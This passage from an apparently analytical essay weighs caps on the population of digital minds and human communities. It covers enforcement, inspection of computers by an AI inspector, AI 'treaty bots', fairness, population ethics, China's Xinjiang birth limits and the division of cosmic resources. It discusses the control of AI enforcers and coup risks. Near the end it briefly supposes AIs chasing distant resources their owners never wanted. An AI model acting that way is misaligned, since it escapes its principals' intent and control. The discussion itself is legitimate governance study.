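Under an energy cap, the population can still grow if each emulation needs less energy. If engineers cut that need by a factor of a thousand, the megawatt could run 62.5 million emulations. The settlement would therefore need separate rules for votes and for any payments that depend on headcount.

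A ceiling would not ensure that C's members lived well either. C could give them all only enough to survive, or use one computer for 365 one-day lives instead of one year-long life. It could also store millions of paused minds using almost no energy, then demand a larger allowance to run them. Adding an endowment requirement to the ceiling would prevent some of this, because each mind would need enough money for a long life before it could be started.

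Caps on computing or energy would do little to limit human births. A farming community uses little computing, and its need for land and food limits its numbers only loosely. Inherited shares of land would matter more for human communities, and their growth would be slow enough to leave decades for negotiation.

### Punishing the creators

All of these rules need a penalty for breaking them. Suppose an illegal copy brings its maker 0.05 units a year for ten years, or 0.5 units in total. If the enforcer finds one illegal copy in ten, the fine for each copy found must exceed 5 units to make illegal copying unprofitable. That is fifty years of upkeep for one mind, and someone who has spent everything on copies cannot pay it.

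De la Croix and Gosseries assume that fines deter everyone. They add that the fines must not affect the children, who are not responsible for being born. This is hard when the maker supports the copies, since fining the maker may leave the copies without upkeep. The law could instead transfer the maker's whole share to the copy. This would deter people who care about their own survival, but it would not deter an emulation who regards the copy as himself.

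A serious objection is that illegal copies could become an underclass. If discovery would lead to deletion or poverty, they would have to hide and could not go to court, and an employer who knew their secret could make them do almost anything by threatening to expose them. Reducing their votes would weaken them further.

The enforcer could protect copies by guaranteeing each one upkeep and legal rights, even if it was made illegally. An exploited copy would then have a reason to report its maker. But a maker who only wanted more people like himself would still get what he wanted, and might even rely on the guarantee to support them. The settlement could remove this benefit by deducting each illegal copy from the number of minds the maker's community may create later, as in Heer's proposal. If community C makes 30 illegal copies, it may create 30 fewer minds later, so its only gain is getting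 the copies sooner.

Withholding future places to offset extra copies works for moderate violations. But if C made a million copies in a week, there would not realistically be enough future places to withhold, and the settlement would owe upkeep to every copy. When copying is fast, the enforcer has to prevent violations, because it cannot correct large ones afterwards without harming the copies.

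### Looking inside every computer

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including private computers. They are concerned with how these minds are treated as well as how many exist, because somebody could secretly create a mind on a computer and imprison, torture or kill it. They compare the protection these minds would need to the services that guard children against abuse.

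Such inspections would threaten privacy and trade secrets, since a human inspector cannot forget the private files they have read. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a machine, report whether a crime was taking place and then forget everything else. If its source code were public, every community could check how it worked.

The inspector would need a clear definition of a mind. Bostrom and Shulman note that people disagree considerably about what makes a system conscious or gives it moral status, so the inspector might mistake ordinary software for a mind or overlook an unusual one. They also warn that cryptography could make some things easier to hide. To address this, a settlement with a ceiling could count unreadable machines against the community's allowance as if they were full of minds.

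Critics can object that the enforcer would end up licensing all computing. A machine that can run a mind can also run a weather forecast or a game, and more machines will be able to run minds as minds become more efficient. If a mind needs only 16 watts, a laptop draws enough power for one.

To limit population, the enforcer could ignore small machines. One hidden mind on a laptop doesn't affect the division of resources, and a million laptops running day and night would be easy to notice. But it matters greatly to that mind whether anyone can rescue it from abuse. Protecting every digital mind would require the thorough inspections that Bostrom and Shulman describe, while a ceiling on energy needs only meters and checks on large sites. A settlement should therefore decide separately how to cap population and how to protect digital minds, and should not use the cap to justify searching every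 private computer.

### Settlers beyond the enforcer's reach

A cap works only where the enforcer can enforce it, which becomes harder with distance. Suppose 100 digital settlers reach a star ten light-years away and start to double every five years. The enforcer would see this ten years late. If its ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, they would need another hundred years to arrive. By then the settlers' population would have doubled 22 times, to about 420 million.

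These settlers might also threaten the communities that obeyed the cap. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a society with access to unclaimed resources in space could soon dwarf those without it and leave them powerless in a conflict. They think a race to grow is more likely than an immediate attack with heavy losses, since a side that becomes overwhelmingly stronger may be able to coerce the other with little effort. Even within the Solar System, most resources lie beyond Earth, so Bostrom and Shulman want new agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty.

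Selection could make the problem worse over time. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who stop at habitable places and later launch "seeds" to settle others. If nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, such as how long they stay in one place and how many seeds they launch. A community that paused to keep its population small could therefore find that others had already taken the places it meant to settle.

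The enforcer could require every departing ship to carry a supervisor, as in Forethought's proposal, but it would have to control every launch. Communities that obey the cap could also expand without adding members by sending machines that have no interests of their own. These machines could claim resources, build defences and wait. A cap on minds would then barely slow these communities in a race, unless such machines turned out to be much less capable than digital minds. A strict ceiling on energy would slow them whatever they sent, so a settlement that fears rivals outside should exempt defence and expansion from the ceiling and put both under joint control.

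### Who would control the enforcer?

An enforcer that can inspect computers, stop launches and refuse hardware could also protect a tyranny. Bostrom and Shulman write that autonomous AI could permanently enforce minority rights or the renunciation of war, but also tyrannical rule. They recommend that several parts of society jointly supervise any AI security forces, with active measures to prevent coups.

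Bostrom and Shulman also describe how communities that distrust one another might build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement between them. The communities could build it together and make it transparent to everyone, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the others cannot detect. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side could inspect it. For example, if communities A and B are farmers and community C consists of expert programmers, A and B would design the bot and C would have to approve it. This makes a hidden flaw less likely, but it fails if A and B cannot build a sufficiently capable machine. Bostrom and Shulman think many treaties would need a bot at least as intelligent as a human.

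An enforcement machine that measures energy use needs less intelligence than one that recognizes minds and judges whether their makers had permission. It also gives whoever controls it less information about people's lives. This is a strong reason to prefer a ceiling with an endowment requirement to quotas or licences, even though the ceiling allows more population growth.

Past population controls also show what an enforcer might do to people who disobey. Cato Unbound's *Population, Fertility, and Liberty* (2011) recalls India's involuntary sterilizations and the forced abortions under China's one-child policy. An enforcer could limit copying by withholding hardware, without touching anyone's body. But digital minds need hardware to live, so if C exceeded its ceiling and the enforcer cut its power, members whose computers shut down could die or remain paused for centuries. The enforcer should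 therefore control the supply of new machines and keep the machines that already host minds running.

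## Can a cap be fair to communities that value having many members?

Suppose communities A, B and C each contain 50 couples, and the enforcer permits 300 births per generation across the settlement. Couples in A and B want two children each. Couples in C want six, because they consider it a religious duty to raise as many as they can. If every couple may have two, couples in A and B can have all the children they want, while each couple in C must have four fewer than it wants.

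That is equal treatment, since the same limit applies to everyone. Under equal burden, every couple would give up the same fraction of the children it wants. The couples want 500 children in total, so each could have 60 per cent of the number it wants.

| Rule | Children per couple, A and B | Children per couple, C | Unmet wishes, A and B | Unmet wishes, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 2 | 2 | 0% | 67% |
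| Equal burden | 1.2 | 3.6 | 40% | 40% |

Equal burden makes A and B shrink to leave room for C. If the enforcer repeats the calculation each generation, C accounts for 60 per cent of the first new generation and 82 per cent of the second. The rule also rewards communities for exaggerating how many children they want. If C's couples claimed to want sixty each, they would get 281 of the 300 births.

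Fairness sometimes requires unequal amounts. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mathers points out that many countries pay disability benefits and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. Mathers uses the example to defend paying humans a higher basic income than digital minds, which may need less to live. C could argue that its members also need more than their neighbours. But disability benefits help people reach a standard of living that others already have, whereas C wants far more children than others have. A believer will answer that a religious duty is not an expensive taste. Even so, it is hard to see why couples in A should have fewer children than they want because of a duty they do not accept.

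An inherited share treats all three communities alike. It also restricts C less than a birth limit would, because C's couples can keep having six children each until their income only just covers their upkeep.

### Reproductive liberty when copying is cheap

The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) cites the right of couples "to decide freely and responsibly the number, spacing and timing of their children". A government may restrict this freedom for the common good only if the restriction is proportional to a legitimate aim and does not discriminate. International standards also rule out compulsory or coercive family planning.

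Some of the reasons for this right do not apply to copying. A limit on hardware, for example, does not interfere with people's bodies. Other reasons still apply, because people may regard descendants as the purpose of their lives, and governments are poor judges of who should have them.

Shulman and Bostrom list three widely accepted principles: reproductive liberty, political equality and transfer payments that do not discriminate. A society can keep all three while its members reproduce slowly, but it has to weaken at least one if some members can copy themselves in an afternoon. C's members could reasonably ask why that should be reproductive liberty, the principle they care about most.

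Under the proportionality test, whether a cap is justified depends on its aim. Inherited shares already protect the resources of A and B, so a cap on births adds nothing there. The settlement can protect their votes by changing the voting rules instead. The case for a cap is strongest when C is about to create minds that nobody can support, or when it could grow strong enough to overthrow the enforcer. A cap for those purposes could be much looser than one that holds C at its present size.

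### What a cap costs on the total view

On the total view in population ethics, the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, whether it comes from better lives or from more of them. Preventing a good life is then a loss, even though the person who would have lived it never exists. Shulman and Bostrom coin the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They write that, on many views that value good new lives, failing to create such beings would be an existential catastrophe because it would drastically reduce the value of the future.

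The size of the loss depends on what the extra minds are like. Suppose a mind whose income just covers its upkeep has zero welfare, and each doubling of its income from that level adds one unit of welfare. The table shows the settlement's 120 units of resources divided equally, first among minds with the usual upkeep of 0.1 and then among minds that need only a hundredth as much.

| Members | Income each | Total welfare, upkeep 0.1 | Total welfare, upkeep 0.001 |
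|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 600 | 2,600 |
| 600 | 0.2 | 600 | 4,600 |
| 1,200 | 0.1 | 0 | 8,000 |
| 44,000 | 0.0027 | – | 64,000 |

With the usual upkeep, a cap at 300 members forfeits little welfare. The best possible number, about 440, would produce only 6 per cent more, and growth to the Malthusian limit would reduce total welfare to zero. With the lower upkeep, the same cap forfeits 96 per cent of the welfare the settlement could achieve. These results assume that life on bare upkeep is worth nothing. If it were well worth living, more growth would be better in both columns. The total view implies that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion and thought it a serious problem for the view.

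The first welfare column also illustrates a criticism by Mathers. Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but the first reason they give for expecting them is that software can multiply quickly. Mathers objects that a huge population can have a strong combined claim even if no member has a stronger claim than a human. Large numbers also don't show that these minds together get more well-being from each unit of resources. In the table, adding 300 members who each need as many resources as the first 300 does not raise the total. Mathers allows that Shulman and Bostrom may only have put a subsection in the wrong place, and most of their other reasons do concern individuals. A single digital mind could need fewer resources, think faster, enjoy longer or more intense pleasures, or have wishes that are easy to satisfy.

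A cap on numbers can stop a million ordinary claims from arising, but it does nothing about one enormous mind whose claim outweighs everyone else's. Nobody knows how welfare changes with the size of a mind, but Shulman and Bostrom consider how it might. If a mind's welfare grows faster than the resources it needs, a few giant minds would produce the most welfare, and the cap would lose nothing on the total view. If welfare grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most, and the cap would lose nearly all of it.

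### People who never exist

On person-affecting views, a cap does not harm the people it prevents from existing. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the idea in 1973: "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On such a view, the settlement has no duty to create anyone, and it has a reason not to create newcomers who would make existing people worse off. Nicholas Agar made a similar argument in 2010 against creating "posthumans", whose claims might override those of humans.

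Even on a person-affecting view, a cap hurts C's present members, who want descendants. The view also stops favouring the cap once the newcomers are alive, because their interests then count like anyone else's. Someone who holds this view should therefore want the settlement to decide on a limit before C grows.

Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of the neutral view would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Mathers replies that they conflate the claim that creating happy people is neutral with the claim that an act can be good only if it makes some particular person better off. The climate example counts against the second claim, since climate policy changes which people are born, but someone can reject that claim and keep the first. This reply seems right, so the objection does not refute the neutral view of caps.

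Many people who see no duty to create happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones. On that view, a cap could be very valuable if C's copies were likely to suffer, but a ban on creating miserable minds would target the problem better than a limit on all minds.

### Does a cap protect whoever is already there?

At the start, A and B together have two-thirds of the members and could vote for a cap that preserves that share forever. C would have good reason to suspect that A and B were calling the cap fair because it served their own interests.

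Shulman and Bostrom discuss several arguments for favouring existing humans over digital minds with equal moral status. One is that states already do more for their own citizens than for needier foreigners, so perhaps a species may do the same for its members. They warn that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other human groups, and ask whether this one is different from a doctrine of racial supremacy. An appeal to social ties would not reliably favour humans, since a person may be closer to a digital mind that works as her assistant than to a stranger on the other side of the world.

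C could test its neighbours' motives by offering to live on its inherited share, give up any extra votes and guarantee every newcomer's upkeep. If A and B still insisted on capping C at 100 members, they would probably be protecting their own position rather than their resources.

### China's birth limits

An authority can set different limits for different groups, as China did when it made its one-child policy looser for ethnic minorities. According to the UN human rights office (OHCHR), Uyghur couples in the western region of Xinjiang could have two children in cities and three in the countryside, one more than couples from the Han majority in both places.

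In 2017 the region ended this exemption by raising the Han limit to the minorities' level. The limit for minorities stayed the same, but the fine for exceeding it tripled and enforcement became much stricter. Births then fell steeply, most of all where Uyghurs were the majority.

| Area | Births per 1,000 people before | Births per 1,000 people after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang, 2017 to 2019 | 15.88 | 8.14 | 49% |
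| Hotan (96% Uyghur), 2016 to 2018 | 20.94 | 8.58 | 59% |
| Kashgar (93% Uyghur), 2016 to 2018 | 18.19 | 7.94 | 56% |

According to official Chinese figures reported in Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese govt figures show sharp decline in Xinjiang birth rate* (2021), the national birth rate fell by only about two per thousand between 2017 and 2019. The figures also show that Xinjiang recorded 243 sterilizations per 100,000 people in 2018, compared with 32 in China as a whole.

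The Chinese government denies using force and says Xinjiang strictly prohibits forced birth control (China Daily, 2021). It emphasizes that the region grew from 21.8 million people in 2010 to 25.9 million in 2020 (State Council Information Office, *Xinjiang Population Dynamics and Data*, 2021). But a ten-year total shows little about the last three years, and it includes people who moved there. The government also attributes the fall in births to urbanization and modernization, which rarely halve a birth rate in two years.

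OHCHR concluded that coercion had probably contributed to the fall. Officials treated frequent childbearing as a sign of religious extremism, and local regulations sent people who broke the birth limits to the region's detention centres. A few women told OHCHR that officials had forced them to have abortions or IUDs, and OHCHR found their accounts credible. It could not establish how widespread the abuses were or whether they continued, because the government had published too little data, especially for the years after 2019.

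An enforcer that can grant C a higher limit can also withdraw it, so C's exemption would depend on good relations with the enforcer. Equal limits would not be enough to protect C either. In Xinjiang, the effects of the rules became more unequal even as the rules became more equal on paper, because the authorities changed how they enforced the rules and whom they suspected. A settlement should therefore write any exemption and limits on penalties into its founding rules, and publish records of inspections and punishments for each community so that outsiders can spot unequal enforcement. The Chinese state was also trying to change the culture of the people it policed. An enforcer with no way of life to promote would have less reason to do this, but C would need some way to check that it was impartial.

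### Room somewhere else

C might accept a tight limit near its neighbours in return for room to grow elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the resources of the future: everything for humans, everything for super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent for super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent for humans. On the total view, the third is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. They suggest that the third may also be more than 90 per cent as good as the first for ordinary humans, because digital minds would create so much wealth.

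Mathers complains that they never explain the 90 per cent figure, and guesses that they assume extra wealth matters less the richer people are. A rough calculation supports the figure if humanity can use distant galaxies. Suppose each tenfold increase in income adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction, and each person needs ten kilowatts to live. If today's population shared the output of 20 billion galaxies, each person would have about 10^34 times what she needs. With 0.01 per cent of that, she would still have 10^30 times what she needs, so she would keep 30 of the 34 tenfold increases, or 88 per cent of her satisfaction. If people could use only the Sun's output, she would keep 68 per cent. Both percentages assume that humans limit their numbers.

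*Stratified Utopia* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, proposes dividing resources by distance from Earth. Familiar ways of life get the Earth and its surroundings, and each shell farther out holds stranger societies, from people with mechanical bodies to simulated worlds and minds designed only for happiness. The essay argues that most everyday values need only modest resources near Earth, while values such as maximizing total welfare can make use of any amount of resources, anywhere, even if they become available later.

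Suppose A values nearby resources a hundred times as much as distant ones, and C the reverse. If they split both kinds equally, each gets half of what it wants. If A takes everything nearby and C everything distant, each gets 99 per cent. This second division is both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution.

The plan suits a community that wants as many happy minds as possible and doesn't mind when they live. It is much less suited to parents who want six children now, since distant galaxies will be out of reach for millions of years. Some religious communities want both large families and a particular place. The essay mentions Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges as places that no distant site can replace. Such a community would need some guaranteed space nearby as well as room far away.

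### When to accept, and what could break the deal

Tomasik (2013) observes in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals can each expect more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. With Shulman and Bostrom's percentages, the human side should accept a compromise if its chance of winning such a fight is below 90 per cent, and the other side should accept if its own chance is below 99.99 per cent. Both therefore gain when the humans' chance is between 0.01 and 90 per cent. The range is wider if fighting would destroy resources.

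Humans would have to agree to the bargain while they are still strong, before most of the minds that would benefit exist. Once in the majority, those minds may see no reason to honour a bargain that others made for them. The deal is worth accepting for A and B only if they can defend what is nearby without C's goodwill. C should insist on some room it can reach within its present members' lifetimes, because its neighbours give up nothing today by promising it remote galaxies.

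*Stratified Utopia* gives its outcome only about a 5 per cent chance and raises several reasons the division might not last. People in A might tell their AIs to make as much money as possible, and the AIs would then pursue distant resources that A had never wanted. Competition might gradually favour whoever plans furthest ahead, until nobody was content with a small share. Contracts might not bind anyone after a million years, and if attack were easier than defence, either side could take what it had given up.

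Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is more optimistic about bargains of this kind and treats partial moral agreement combined with trade as the most likely route to a very good future. But Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that threats could ruin such bargains. A group that knows what its neighbours most dread can threaten to create it, and may sometimes carry out the threat. A majority might also ban what a minority values most. For example, A and B could forbid C's way of life, even in galaxies they would never visit, if they believed C's members were suffering there. A ban on creating miserable minds, with inspections that C accepts in advance, would address the reasonable part of this worry.

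The communities could take turns instead, with A's way of life everywhere for a million years and C's afterwards. *Stratified Utopia* rejects this because it would eventually require evicting A's descendants from their homes. Permanent borders avoid that and let C start growing on its own side as soon as it gets there.
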